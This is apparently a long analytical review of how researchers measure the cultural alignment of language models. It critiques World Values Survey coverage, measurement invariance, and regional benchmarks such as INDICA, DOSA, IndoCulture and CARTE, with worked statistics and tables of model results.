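| In country A, half answer 1 and half answer 5; everyone in country B answers 3 | 3 | None, because both averages are 3 | 100%, because everyone in A scores 0.6 and everyone in B scores 1 |

If everyone in country A answers 2, everyone in country B answers 4, and the model answers 3, the countries have different values but the model is equally close to both. If the model answered 4 instead, country would explain all of the variance in alignment, even though nobody's values had changed.

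In the European results, the people and their answers were the same for all ten models, but country explained 7.3% of the variance in alignment with one model and 27.8% with another. That difference can only come from the models' answers. To find out whether Europeans' values cluster by country, researchers would have to analyze the survey answers without comparing them with a model's.

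## What attitude surveys measure and whom they reach

Better analysis can't recover answers to questions researchers never asked, or the views of people they never reached. Critics say that research on cultural alignment favors whatever a questionnaire can record. This criticism combines three complaints: surveys measure attitudes instead of conduct, they miss some groups, and the same question may not measure the same thing everywhere. Replacing countries with smaller groups would ease some of these problems and make others worse.

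### Attitudes and conduct

Taras and Steel (2009) report in *Beyond Hofstede* that almost all of 136 publicly available instruments for measuring culture measure only values. The GLOBE project set out to measure practices separately, but it used items about what people believe rather than what they do, such as whether people in the respondent's society think it is worse for a boy to fail in school than for a girl. Attitude questions are popular, including in language model research, partly because the answers are the easiest data to collect in many countries.

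A difference in values may also have little to do with culture. Taras and Steel sent a list of 27 value dimensions to 36 leading scholars of cross-cultural management and asked how far culture determines each one. The nearly 80% who replied rated most of the dimensions, including most facets of individualism–collectivism, as barely or not at all affected by culture. This is the opinion of fewer than 30 people in one field, but it is relevant to alignment research because individualism is one of the six dimensions on which researchers score models.

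Surveys of values leave out practices, such as how people greet each other, and tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot put into words. An employee in Tokyo may know exactly how indirect to be when refusing a manager's invitation but be unable to give a rule for it. A model could not learn how to write that refusal from survey answers about how important it is to have a boss one can respect.

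Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, argue that a model could endorse hierarchy in a questionnaire and still write bluntly to a manager. To test the writing, they had American employees of a technology company compose five emails from a subordinate to a supervisor: a request for more time, a refusal, a disagreement, an apology and a thank-you. GPT-4.5 translated each email into Japanese with three prompts, and 50 native speakers rated all 15 translations from 1 to 7.

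| Prompt | Main changes in the Japanese | Appropriate tone | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the email | Kept first names but added a respectful suffix | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Also name a Japanese supervisor as the reader and ask for a polite tone | Used family names and intensified apologies and thanks | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Also explain Japanese business etiquette | Added job titles and more self-deprecating phrases | 5.83 | 5.64 |

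Both longer prompts produced a significantly more appropriate tone than the plain one, but the difference between the two longer prompts could be due to chance. Only the prompt with etiquette rules significantly raised willingness to comply. None of the prompts consistently changed how direct the emails were about their purpose, although Japanese business writing tends to be less direct than American.

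The gains are modest, and the plain translations already scored well above the midpoint. Tenzer and colleagues also didn't give GPT-4.5 a values questionnaire, so they haven't shown that a model can match Japanese values and still write inappropriately. They do show that one short addition to the prompt can change the same model's tone, which a single score for its values wouldn't reveal. Their prompts improved the emails while keeping nationality as the unit of culture, so researchers can study conduct without giving up countries.

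### Whom the World Values Survey reaches

The World Values Survey aims to represent all adults who have lived in a country's private households for at least six months, whatever their citizenship or language. In its seventh wave, each national team had to translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population. Most teams needed an effective sample of 1,200, which is a sample that gives the same precision as 1,200 people chosen completely at random, so a team may have to interview more. Countries with fewer than 2 million people needed an effective sample of 1,000, and large, diverse ones such as China and the United States needed 1,500.

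A survey can cover nearly all of a country's population and still miss most of an ethnic group. According to Pew Research Center's *Appendix C* (2023), the 2018 survey in China covered provinces and regions with 98% of the country's adults but left out Tibet and Xinjiang, where many of China's Tibetans and most of its Uyghurs live. The 2012 survey also omitted both, along with five other areas.

In Myanmar, the 2020 World Values Survey covered 91% of the population but left out Kachin, Kayah, Chin and Rakhine, four of the seven states associated with ethnic minorities. The survey's *Wave 7* technical report attributes the omission to fighting and to the states' small populations, which meant that skipping them saved time and money without reducing national coverage much. The team also deleted some questions it considered too sensitive for the country.

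The World Values Survey drew its sample in Lebanon from a list that contained 810,000 of the country's 877,000 households. According to the survey, the missing households were in Beirut's southern suburbs and the far south, where many Shia Muslims live.

These omissions are defensible if the aim is a national average, because an area with few people can't change it much. South Korea's team left out the island of Jeju because it has less than 1% of the population. But a researcher who regroups the data by region or ethnicity will have no answers from the missing areas, and few or none from ethnic groups that live mainly there.

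Migrants' chances of taking part in the World Values Survey depend on the country. The Russian team included migrants and temporary residents, but not people in prisons, military settlements, hospitals or boarding houses. New Zealand's team drew names from the electoral roll, which covers citizens and permanent residents, so someone on a temporary work visa couldn't be chosen. A comparison of migrants in the two countries could therefore include temporary residents in Russia but not those in New Zealand.

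The 15% rule for languages means many minorities may have to answer in their second language. In Czechia, IHSN's *Language at home (Q272)*, a catalog entry for the survey data, lists four Romani speakers among 1,200 respondents. Many Roma speak Czech at home, so the sample probably included more than four Roma, but a researcher who identified them by home language would find only those four.

### What 36 people can tell a researcher

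A minority that makes up 3% of the population supplies about 36 people in a sample of 1,200. If half of them answer yes to a question, the margin of error at 95% confidence, assuming simple random sampling, is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 36) = 0.163, or about 16 percentage points

The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 66%. The margin of error for the whole sample is 2.8 points. To match that precision for the minority, a survey would need 1,200 of its members, or a national sample of 40,000. Two minorities of this size would have to differ by about 23 points before a researcher could rule out chance.

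The real margin of error is often larger because interviewers question several people in the same place. In Myanmar, they aimed for 12 interviews in each of 100 urban wards and villages. If a minority lives in its own villages, all 36 of its respondents could come from just three of those villages, and neighbors tend to give similar answers. If differences between villages accounted for 10% of the variance in answers, the margin would grow from 16 points to about 24.

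Combining three waves of the survey would give about 108 people and a margin of error of 9 points under simple random sampling, but would mix answers collected over a decade or more. A better solution is to interview extra members of the minority and give each of them less weight in the national average. This would be fairly easy in New Zealand, where the electoral roll identifies Māori voters, but most minorities aren't marked on any such list.

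### Does a question work the same way everywhere?

Comparing groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that a question works the same way in each group. Two people with the same attitude should tend to give the same answer, whichever group they belong to. A simple model of an answer is

answer = starting point + strength × attitude

Suppose people in two countries have the same average attitude to divorce, 4, and the strength is 1 in both, meaning that the answer rises by one point for each point of attitude. The starting point is 1 in one country and 2 in the other, because the translated question uses a milder word for "justifiable". The average answers will be 5 and 6, although the average attitudes are the same. If the strength differs too, the error depends on the attitude, so subtracting a fixed amount won't correct it.

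Researchers usually test for invariance by checking whether answers to related questions correlate in the same way in each country. Alemán and Woods (2016) tested the WVS measure of self-expression values, one of the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, and found that it was not invariant across countries. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) recalls trying a similar test with a colleague. The answers followed such different patterns across countries that the statistical model never reached a solution.

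Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, who founded the WVS, replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016) that researchers should judge a measure mainly by its links to other facts. Their example was emancipative values, which concern freedom of choice and equality. They wrote that answers to the questions about these values may not correlate at all among individuals, while national averages still have strong links to other national characteristics. In a response published in Rudnev's *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel added that insisting on internal coherence leads scholars to reject measures with such strong links.

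Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) later argued in *Non-invariance?* that failed invariance tests result largely from arithmetic. If nearly everyone in a country chooses the lowest option on a scale, answers vary little, so related questions will seem only weakly correlated. A country with more varied answers would show a stronger correlation even if people in both places understood the questions identically.

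Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, called several of these arguments conceptually and statistically wrong. One dispute is over what an index of values is. The answers that make it up should correlate if they share one cause, as symptoms of an illness do, but they needn't if the index adds up separate things, as a cost-of-living index adds up prices. Meuleman and colleagues also objected that checking a measure's links to other facts already assumes that its scores are comparable.

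Welzel's side answered with a mathematical proof in *Against the Mainstream*. In *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research*, Zhirkov and Welzel (2024) then used questions on sexual emancipation to challenge the assumption that failed equivalence tests show that respondents understand the questions differently. The two sides still disagree.

Welzel's defense is more useful for comparing countries than for placing a model among them. A correlation with democracy or wealth can support a ranking of countries, but it doesn't show that the distance between a model's answers and Jordan's average means the same as an equal distance from Sweden's. A model also has no form of government or national income to check its score against. The nearest equivalent would be to test whether the score predicts the model's behavior, for example in the emails it writes.

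### Do the questions work on models?

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 survey questions to five models and changed only the presentation. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of a step on a four-point question. A model could therefore appear to match a different country because a researcher reversed the options.

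They also tested whether alignment on some issues predicts alignment on others:

1. They divided 65 countries among the five models, and each model answered Hofstede's questions for its 13 countries.
2. An algorithm grouped the countries by their scores on all six of Hofstede's dimensions.
3. It grouped them again using every smaller combination of dimensions.
4. They compared the groupings with a measure on which 1 means identical and about 0 means no better than chance.

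Agreement was close to chance with only one or a few dimensions and rose above 0.8 with most of them. This is a good reason not to judge a model's overall alignment from a handful of topics. But human scores followed much the same pattern, so the problem is not specific to models. Where a country's people stand on one dimension is a poor predictor of where they stand on the others.

Some of the rise is also automatic, since a grouping based on five dimensions shares most of its data with one based on six. The test measures whether countries fall into the same groups, which doesn't directly show whether a model that is close to India on individualism is also close to India on power distance.

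Khan and colleagues then asked models to answer as people from each of 15 countries. The models' answers were 6.14 times as far from human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. With an optimized prompt, they were 1.94 times as far. Part of that gap probably comes from comparing a model's single choice with a national average, which can fall between two options.

Forcing a model to choose can make it appear to have a preference. Earlier research reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. Khan and colleagues reproduced a ranking of 11 countries when the model had to favor one side. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

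In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) compared forced choices with free answers. Five models answered ten WVS questions and Hofstede's 24 as a 52-year-old married man from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. The questions came in two multiple-choice formats, one with the options reversed, and two free-answer formats, one of which demanded a clear stance. GPT-4o matched the free answers to survey options, and was about 96% accurate in a manual check of 200.

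In one example, GPT-4o rated the importance of God to a German man at 6 out of 10. When the scale was reversed, it answered 8, equivalent to 3 on the original scale.

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match cultures better when they can answer freely, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that format matters. With English prompts, a free format had the highest partial-credit score on the World Values Survey questions in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and country, when chance would produce 7 or 8. The Bengali results are unreliable because most of the scores repeat the English ones, shifted by one column, which looks like a copying error.

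The question also changed in the free formats, from how justifiable abortion is to what one thinks of the statement that abortion is always justifiable.

Unlike multiple choice, free answers could show when a model gave no classifiable opinion. This happened in about 5% to 7% of free answers for Germany and the United States, mostly on God and abortion, but never for Bangladesh. Kabir and colleagues think this reflects German and American respect for individual choice. Developers also train models to avoid taking sides on such topics, which could explain these answers but not why they occurred for only two of the three countries.

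Observing what models do is not necessarily more reliable than asking them questions. Khan and colleagues had models rate cover letters rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or collectivist. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of the six dimensions, as did changing the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach. Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may be more consistent.

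### What surveys offer that interviews don't

The national teams of the World Values Survey (WVS) publish its omissions, so critics can list them. The seventh wave covers 64 countries and societies and more than 80,000 respondents, and anyone can download the data for free for non-commercial use. The survey repeats many of its questions about every five years, which lets researchers check old results and track change.

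Interviews with a few informants can explain why people act as they do, but can't show how common a view is. If only 55% of a community held a view, five members picked at random would still all hold it about 5% of the time. Researchers also seldom pick informants at random, and often rely on people who are easy to reach or who share a language with them.

Obradovich and colleagues call surveys "scalable but sparse" and fieldwork "restricted but rich". Tenzer and colleagues' close reading of 20 emails took about 50 hours, so repeating it for 60 countries would be a large project.

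This defense applies to surveys of people and doesn't justify giving models the same questionnaire. Researchers could keep the WVS as evidence of what people think and test models in other ways, such as asking them to describe a country's range of opinion or write to someone who lives there. Kabir and colleagues suggest using survey data to train models as well as to test them.

### What smaller units would change

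Surveying groups smaller than countries still wouldn't show how people behave. A survey that asks Bavarians the usual questions records what they say about their values, but not how they write to their managers.

Smaller units might represent people better, but only with new data. Dividing existing samples increases the margin of error and can't add people the survey left out. Where new samples are too expensive, researchers could at least report how widely answers vary within each country. Taras and Steel cite a review of 532 studies that measured culture. All of the studies reported averages, but fewer than half reported any measure of spread.

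Some units would be easier to compare than countries. Two regions of one country often share a language, a translation and a survey company, so differences in their answers are less likely to come from the wording. Members of a religion or diaspora live in different countries, so they would still answer different translations. Tests of invariance also need far more than 36 people per group.

The instability of models' answers would become a bigger problem if researchers compared models with regions instead of countries. Groups within a country may differ by much less than countries do, but reversing the options would shift a model's answers by just as much. If two regions were 0.05 apart on Khan and colleagues' scale, a format effect of 0.114 would be more than twice the difference between them. Researchers would first have to ask each question in several formats and check that the result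 held.

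## What tests find when regions replace countries

Researchers who test language models on regions have mostly asked about customs rather than attitudes. They check whether a model can correctly describe a gift, a festival or a wedding outfit, so they need a list of right answers for each region. The way they compile this list strongly affects how much a country's regions appear to differ.

Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom*, introduced INDICA, a benchmark covering North, South, East, West and Central India. They asked residents what people most often give to new parents. The answer was jewelry in the North, bangles in the South, jewelry and sweets in Central India, and clothes in both the East and the West. A test with a single correct answer for all of India would have marked the rest wrong.

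### How INDICA works

Madhusudan and colleagues built the benchmark in six steps:

1. They chose eight areas of everyday life, such as food, festivals, education and traffic, from a list that anthropologists use to classify cultural practices.
2. With help from GPT-4, they wrote 611 open questions and removed any that were ambiguous or about official facts.
3. They recruited five people from each region through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. Each had lived in the region for most of their life and answered all 611 questions.
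4. They accepted an answer for a region if at least four of the five people gave it. GPT-4o made a first assessment, and two people checked every case.
5. They kept the 515 questions on which at least one region had an accepted answer. This left 1,630 regional answers.
6. They compared the accepted answers between regions and counted a match only if both described exactly the same practice.

### What the 39.4% figure measures

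All five regions had an accepted answer on only 132 of the 515 questions, and the five answers matched on 52 of those (39.4%). Madhusudan and colleagues conclude from this that everyday cultural knowledge in India is mostly regional. Their abstract gives the percentage without mentioning the 132, so readers may think the answers matched on 39.4% of all 515 questions, when the share is 10%. An appendix gives slightly different counts, with 49 matches out of 106 (46%).

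The 10% figure mixes disagreement between regions with disagreement within them. On 383 of the 515 questions, at least one region's panel failed to agree, so the regions couldn't all match. The results by topic have the same problem, because they also use all the questions. All five regions matched on 12 of 53 questions about traffic but only 2 of 109 about festivals and rituals. Festivals certainly differ between regions, but people in the same region may also celebrate them differently.

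The 39.4% figure avoids this problem but sets a demanding standard, because one region is enough to break the agreement. Suppose each region independently follows a national custom 83% of the time. All five will then follow it together in

0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83 = 39%

of cases. A country could therefore produce almost exactly the reported figure even if each of its regions followed the national custom five times out of six. In this example, any two regions would match at least 69% of the time. The actual rates run from 60% for South and East India to 68% for North and Central India. India's regions thus differ somewhat more than those in the example, but any two of them still agree more often than not.

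The matching rule also has a large effect on how much regions appear to agree. Madhusudan and colleagues count "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about fabrics for celebrations. GPT-4o, which looked for any shared idea, found a match in 88% of 2,197 comparisons between pairs of regions. Human reviewers removed many of these matches and added few, which lowered the figure to 59%. A reader who thinks that "silk" and "silk and cotton" mostly agree would put the true figure between the two.

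### What five people can establish

A panel of five can easily miss a common custom. The table shows how often at least four of the five would name a custom if researchers picked the panelists at random and each named the customs they follow.

| Share of people who follow the custom | Chance that one panel agrees on it | Chance that all five panels do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 34% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 74% | 22% |
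| 90% | 92% | 65% |

A custom that 80% of people in every region follow is national by most standards, but all five panels would agree on it only 22% of the time. This helps explain why so few questions had five accepted answers.

Small panels can also create false differences. Suppose half the people in each of two regions prefer silk and half prefer cotton. Each panel has a 38% chance of settling on a fabric. When both panels do, they will choose different fabrics half the time, even though the regions have the same preferences.

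East India had the fewest accepted answers, 276 compared with 354 for West India. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the East is more internally diverse. That is plausible, but the same five people answered every question for the region, so one unusual panelist could have lowered its count. If 80% of people follow a custom, replacing one panelist with someone who never names it would cut the chance of agreement from 74% to 41%.

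"East India" is also a broad label. It usually covers Bihar, Jharkhand, Odisha and West Bengal, and INDICA has no separate region for the north-east. *SANSKRITI* (2025), a benchmark that sorts questions about Indian culture by state, found that models did poorly on Bihar, Jharkhand and north-eastern states such as Sikkim and Tripura. They did better on Delhi, Maharashtra and other states with internationally known cities. Five people can't represent all the states in one of INDICA's regions, and the residence rule would allow all five to come from the same state. Madhusudan and colleagues recruited online, so the panels probably also had too few rural people and too few people who don't speak English.

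### How models did when the question named a region

To test models, Madhusudan and colleagues put the region's name in each question, as in "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?" Eight models answered each of the 1,630 questions 30 times, and Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The models were fully correct 13.4% to 20.9% of the time. With half credit for partly correct answers, they scored about 50% to 53%.

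| Model | Fully correct | With half credit | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL | 20.9% | 51.6% | 17.8% |
| Grok-4 Fast | 19.6% | 52.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.6% | 52.4% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.2% | 50.3% | 17.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 16.2% | 50.4% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.9% | 49.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.1% | 51.7% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.4% | 51.1% | 11.3% |

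The low scores for fully correct answers understate how well the models did, because the grading instructions treated any significant detail beyond the panel's answer as a fault, even if it was accurate. For example, when asked what ornaments men in Central India wear every day, Qwen3 VL mentioned a chain, a wristwatch and sometimes a ring or a thread. The accepted answer was "rings", so it received half credit.

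In a sample of 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 contained too much information, one contained too little, and ten had both faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had the fewest incorrect answers of any model, but the second-fewest fully correct ones. The scores therefore partly measure how briefly a model answers. They also don't show that the models know regional customs well, because the grades don't separate true extra details from false ones.

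The ranking of the models means little because their scores with half credit are all within about three points of each other, and human graders disagreed with Gemini's grades on 12% to 13% of a sample of 200 answers.

Each model's share of fully correct answers also varied by only 3 to 5 points across the five large regions. Models may still know some parts of India much better than others, but a comparison of regions this large doesn't show it.

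### Which region models treat as typical

In a second test, Madhusudan and colleagues left out the region's name. They took 79 questions on which at least three regions had different accepted answers and turned them into multiple-choice questions about "Indian cultural practices". Each option gave the answer from one or more regions without naming them. They then compared how often a model chose each region's answer with how often it would have done so by chance.

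Averaged over the eight models, answers from Central India came up 37% more often than chance and answers from North India 21% more often. Those from the South came up 12% less often, those from the East 18% less often and those from the West 27% less often. The abstract's claim that models chose Central and North India 30% to 40% more often than expected therefore matches the average for Central India but is too high for North India.

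A national test can't produce this kind of result. If its answer key came mostly from the north of the country, a model skewed toward the north would score well.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears. Madhusudan and colleagues report that, for every model, chance would produce such a pattern less than once in a thousand times. But they counted 30 runs of each question as separate observations, which turned 79 questions into 2,370 choices per model. If a model always repeated its first answer, the extra runs would add no information, and the largest test statistic would fall from 209 to 7, below the 9.5 needed for significance at the 5% level. Answers probably vary somewhat between runs, so the real strength of the evidence lies between these extremes. All eight models leaned the same way, but they answered the same 79 questions, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

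Choosing at random is also a questionable standard for fairness. The five regions differ in population, so a model that gave the answer most Indians would recognize might favor some regions without being wrong about India.

Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the leaning comes from the large amount of Hindi text online, from the way models split other Indian languages into less meaningful fragments, and from Bollywood films. They didn't test these explanations. The Bollywood explanation seems odd because the industry is based in Mumbai, in the region whose answers models chose least, though its films are in Hindi and often show northern customs.

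### Tests of states and provinces from 2024

Two older benchmarks used smaller units than INDICA. Both tested models that are well out of date, so the models' scores matter less than the differences between places.

In *DOSA*, Seth, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) collected 615 foods, crafts, festivals, landmarks and other things that people in 18 Indian states consider important to their culture. They first asked people in each state to list such things, then had pairs from the same state play a guessing game in which one person gave up to five clues and the other had two guesses. They later gave models the same clues and the name of the state.

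GPT-4 identified 75% of the items from the first lists for Kerala but only 22% of those for Chhattisgarh. Scores also differed widely within the same region. In the south, they were 70% for Tamil Nadu, 54% for Telangana, 47% for Karnataka and 43% for Andhra Pradesh. A single score for South India, like those in INDICA, would not show these differences.

However, the state scores are imprecise. Kerala's first list had 16 items and Chhattisgarh's had nine, so one more correct guess would have raised Chhattisgarh's score from 22% to 33%. GPT-4 identified 71% of Jharkhand's items, one of its best results, but *SANSKRITI* found that models did poorly on that state. A state's rank may therefore depend on which customs researchers ask about.

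After the game, Seth and colleagues asked the players for more items, and the models did much worse on these than on the first lists. Players said many of the earlier items were well known across India. One said the game had reminded them of things so familiar that they don't usually think of them as different. A short survey may therefore collect the customs that outsiders already know and make a model look better informed than it is.

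The same pattern appeared when the models confused Karwa Chauth with Teej, even though the questions named the state and gave specific clues. Women fast for their husbands' long lives at both festivals, but Karwa Chauth is Punjabi and often appears in Bollywood films, while people celebrate Teej mainly in Uttar Pradesh and Rajasthan. A question about a festival of this kind "in India" wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

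In *IndoCulture*, Koto, Mahendra and colleagues (2024) did something similar for 11 provinces of Indonesia. They hired two residents of each province to write short scenes with one correct ending and two wrong ones. In one scene from North Sumatra, two colleagues have the same clan name on their mothers' side, and the correct ending is that they can't marry. The benchmark has 2,429 scenes, of which 76% concern customs specific to one province.

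IndoCulture compares the effects of naming a country and naming a region. GPT-4 chose the right ending 69.1% of the time when the prompt gave no location, 71.8% when it named Indonesia and 75.9% when it named the province, a gain of 4.1 points over naming the country. Naming the province helped partly because the test's writers chose wrong endings that could be right in other provinces, so some scenes may have no single correct ending unless the province is given. The test was also in Indonesian, which already pointed to the country.

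GPT-4's accuracy on province-specific scenes ranged from 63% for East Java to 89% for Bali, even when the province was named. Koto and colleagues suggest that more text exists about Bali because of its tourism and about West Java because it is close to Jakarta. A national score would average Bali with provinces on which the model was much less accurate.

Koto and colleagues report that local people scored 100%, but this follows from the method. The two writers from each province answered each other's questions, and the researchers discarded those the writers got wrong. This removed 361 of 3,162 scenes, or 11%. Some of these were probably unclear or mistaken, but others may have described customs that only one of the two writers knew.

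### A cheaper test of French regions

Researchers outside Asia have also begun to test regional knowledge. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) covers all 13 regions of mainland France and Corsica with 3,132 multiple-choice questions. It cites earlier work on Basque and Saudi regional knowledge.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions using French documents rather than input from residents. Two volunteers checked a quarter of the questions and judged 89% of them correct. Claude Opus 5 screened the rest, guided by the volunteers' comments. The volunteers later reviewed the questions that nearly all the models got wrong.

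Accuracy differed by 12 points between the best-known and least-known regions. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered about 95% of the questions correctly, compared with about 76% for the best of the 32 smaller models that Almeida Carneiro and colleagues ran themselves. An earlier Gemini model wrote the questions, which may have helped the newer one.

Drawing questions from documents lets researchers cover a whole country quickly, but it changes what a test measures. CARTE includes questions on regional economies, transport and population as well as traditions and dialect. A model can correctly name the port that handles the most freight in Normandie without being able to describe how people there behave at a funeral. The volunteers most often complained that a question was about all of France rather than one region, and some national questions remain in the benchmark.

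*Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) is about how models treat people from each of China's 34 provincial-level regions, rather than what the models know about regional customs.

### Measuring agreement within a country

INDICA's rule that four of five people must agree treats each question separately, whereas cultural consensus theory considers a whole set of questions together. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor applied the theory to the World Values Survey. The calculation has these steps:

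1. Put the answers in a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each question.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of people. The resulting table is the agreement matrix.
3. Find the first factor, which is the single pattern that explains as much of this agreement as possible. The more it explains, the stronger the consensus.
4. Give each person a competence score, which is meant to show how closely their answers follow that pattern.
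5. Average the answers to each question, giving more weight to people with higher scores. The result is the group's consensus answer.

If every pair of people in a group has the same correlation, the share that the first factor explains is

(1 + (number of people − 1) × correlation) / number of people

For five people with a correlation of 0.5, this is (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5, or 60%. Suppose two people with competence scores of 0.9 answer 2 to a question, and a third with a score of 0.2 answers 4. The plain average is 2.7, but weighting the answers by competence gives a consensus answer of 2.2, closer to the majority. "Competence" here means being typical, since a question about values has no correct answer.

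### Ethnically uniform and diverse countries

Pothugunta and Lalor chose ten countries by ethnic fractionalization, which is the chance that two randomly chosen residents belong to different ethnic groups. Their five uniform countries were Japan (0.01), the Netherlands (0.11), Armenia (0.13), Greece (0.16) and Germany (0.17). The five diverse ones were the United States (0.49), Mexico (0.54), Malaysia (0.59), Colombia (0.60) and Peru (0.66).

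The researchers asked ten models 146 survey questions about each country, using six wordings of each prompt. They treated the resulting 60 sets of answers per country as 60 respondents, then found one consensus for the country's people and another for the models. The table shows how often the two consensus answers matched, and how much more of the agreement the first factor explained for models than for people. A negative number on the second measure means that people agreed with each other more than the models did.

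| Topic | Matching answers, uniform countries | Matching answers, diverse countries | Extra agreement among models, uniform countries | Extra agreement among models, diverse countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic values | 32% | 28% | 8 points | 14 points |
| Ethical values and norms | 50% | 34% | −22 | −10 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | 44% | −31 | −3 |
| Political culture and regimes | 49% | 24% | 4 | 15 |
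| Political interest and participation | 41% | 49% | 3 | 7 |
| Corruption | 88% | 80% | 12 | 23 |
| Migration | 65% | 25% | 9 | 12 |
| Security | 37% | 77% | −7 | 8 |
| Science and technology | 48% | 36% | 15 | 20 |
| Religious values | 80% | 100% | 18 | 17 |
| Trust and membership of organizations | 54% | 40% | −1 | 5 |
| Social values and stereotypes | 63% | 61% | 7 | 4 |

On corruption and religion, the models usually reached the same consensus answers as people but agreed on them more strongly. On science and economic values, the models agreed with each other on answers that mostly differed from people's. Pothugunta and Lalor see both patterns as signs that models make a country look more uniform than it is.

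The design probably exaggerates this. Most of the prompts asked how "someone from" the country would answer, and 60 descriptions of a typical person should vary less than 60 actual people. The 60 sets of answers also came from just ten models, each given six wordings of the prompt. If different models' answers had a correlation of 0.3 and each model gave the same answers to all six wordings, the first factor would explain 37% of the agreement, compared with 31% for 60 separate respondents with the same correlation.

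Only one difference between uniform and diverse countries remained significant after a correction for testing 12 topics. On happiness and well-being, models fell short of human agreement by 31 points in the uniform countries but only 3 in the diverse ones. The share of matching answers didn't differ significantly on any topic. But with five countries in each group, only very large differences could have reached significance, and even the gap on migration, 65% compared with 25%, did not.

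Even the significant result may have little to do with ethnic diversity. The questions in that category measure hardship rather than values, asking whether the respondent's family has recently gone without food, medicine, income or safe shelter, or felt unsafe from crime at home. Four of the five uniform countries are fairly rich, while four of the five diverse ones are in Latin America or Southeast Asia, so the difference could reflect wealth.

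The study still fits one consensus to each country, so Malaysia's Malay, Chinese and Indian respondents all contribute to the same answer key. The scoring formula could hide a division between groups, because it measures how strongly each person's answers are tied to the main pattern but ignores whether they agree with that pattern or oppose it.

If half of a country answers 1, 4, 1, 4 to four questions and the other half answers 4, 1, 4, 1, the first factor explains all of the agreement, everyone receives the top competence score, and the consensus answer to every question is 2.5, which nobody gave. Real divisions are rarely this neat, but to find them, researchers would need to check the direction of people's scores or analyze each ethnic group separately. Pothugunta and Lalor suggest applying the method to subcultures in future work.

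### What regional tests add, and what they cost

Unlike national scores, a regional test can show that a model's answers about a country mainly reflect one part of it, or are much more accurate for a tourist province than for its neighbors. But none of these benchmarks compares regions across a border. INDICA can show that West Bengal's region differs from Central India, but not whether West Bengal has more in common with Bangladesh than with the rest of India. So it can't establish whether regions are better units than countries. Its questions are also about customs, so its results don't contradict studies that find national clusters in values.

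The main cost is finding people who can supply or check the answers.

| Source | Places covered | People who supplied or checked answers | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madhusudan and colleagues | 5 regions of India | 5 residents per region | Differences between states |
| Seth and colleagues | 18 Indian states | 260 participants in total | 10 of the 28 states; people without good English |
| Koto and colleagues | 11 provinces of Indonesia | 2 residents per province | Most of the 38 provinces |
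| Almeida Carneiro and colleagues | 13 regions of France | 2 volunteers in total | Overseas regions; customs missing from documents |

Wages are a fairly small part of this cost. Madhusudan and colleagues paid $8 an hour, and each participant filled in 41 forms that took 20 to 67 minutes each, so wages for all 25 participants came to between $2,700 and $9,200. At the same rate, wages for panels of five in each of India's 28 states and 8 union territories would be about $20,000 to $66,000.

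Recruitment is harder to scale. When some writers fell behind, Koto and colleagues couldn't find replacements from the same provinces, and East Nusa Tenggara ended up with 103 scenes, compared with 299 for West Sumatra. Seth and colleagues had planned to include Madhya Pradesh but couldn't collect data there. Models may also be least accurate about the places where recruitment fails, if few people there are online.

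Checking the answers also becomes harder as the number of regions grows. Five regions form 10 pairs, but 36 states and territories form 630, and each pair must be compared on every question that both have answered. Madhusudan and colleagues' reviewers overruled GPT-4o's judgment on 29% of such comparisons, so relying on a similar model alone would have changed the result.

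## What happens when models are steered by finer group labels or by individual

A prompt can describe a person by region, class and education as well as nationality. The extra detail might bring a model's answers closer to that person's views, or it might only replace a stereotype of Egyptians with one of working-class Egyptians. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues, 2024) tested such profiles on four models, including GPT-3.5.

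One study used real WVS respondents in Egypt and the United States. It matched each Egyptian with an American of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status, which gave 303 profiles per country. Each prompt described one respondent, including the region where they lived, and told the model to answer one of 30 survey questions as that person would.

They then compared the model's answer with the respondent's, giving full credit for an exact match and partial credit for a close answer. On a five-point scale, an answer one step away earned 0.75. They scored only the questions that the matched Egyptian and American had answered differently.

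The models scored 59% on average for the Americans and 47% for the Egyptians, or 34% and 27% counting only exact matches. They also scored higher for people with more education and people from higher social classes. A prompt that told GPT-3.5 to think like an anthropologist, weighing the person's background and experiences, raised its score for Egypt from 48% to 51%. But this prompt also let the model reason before answering, which may explain the gain.

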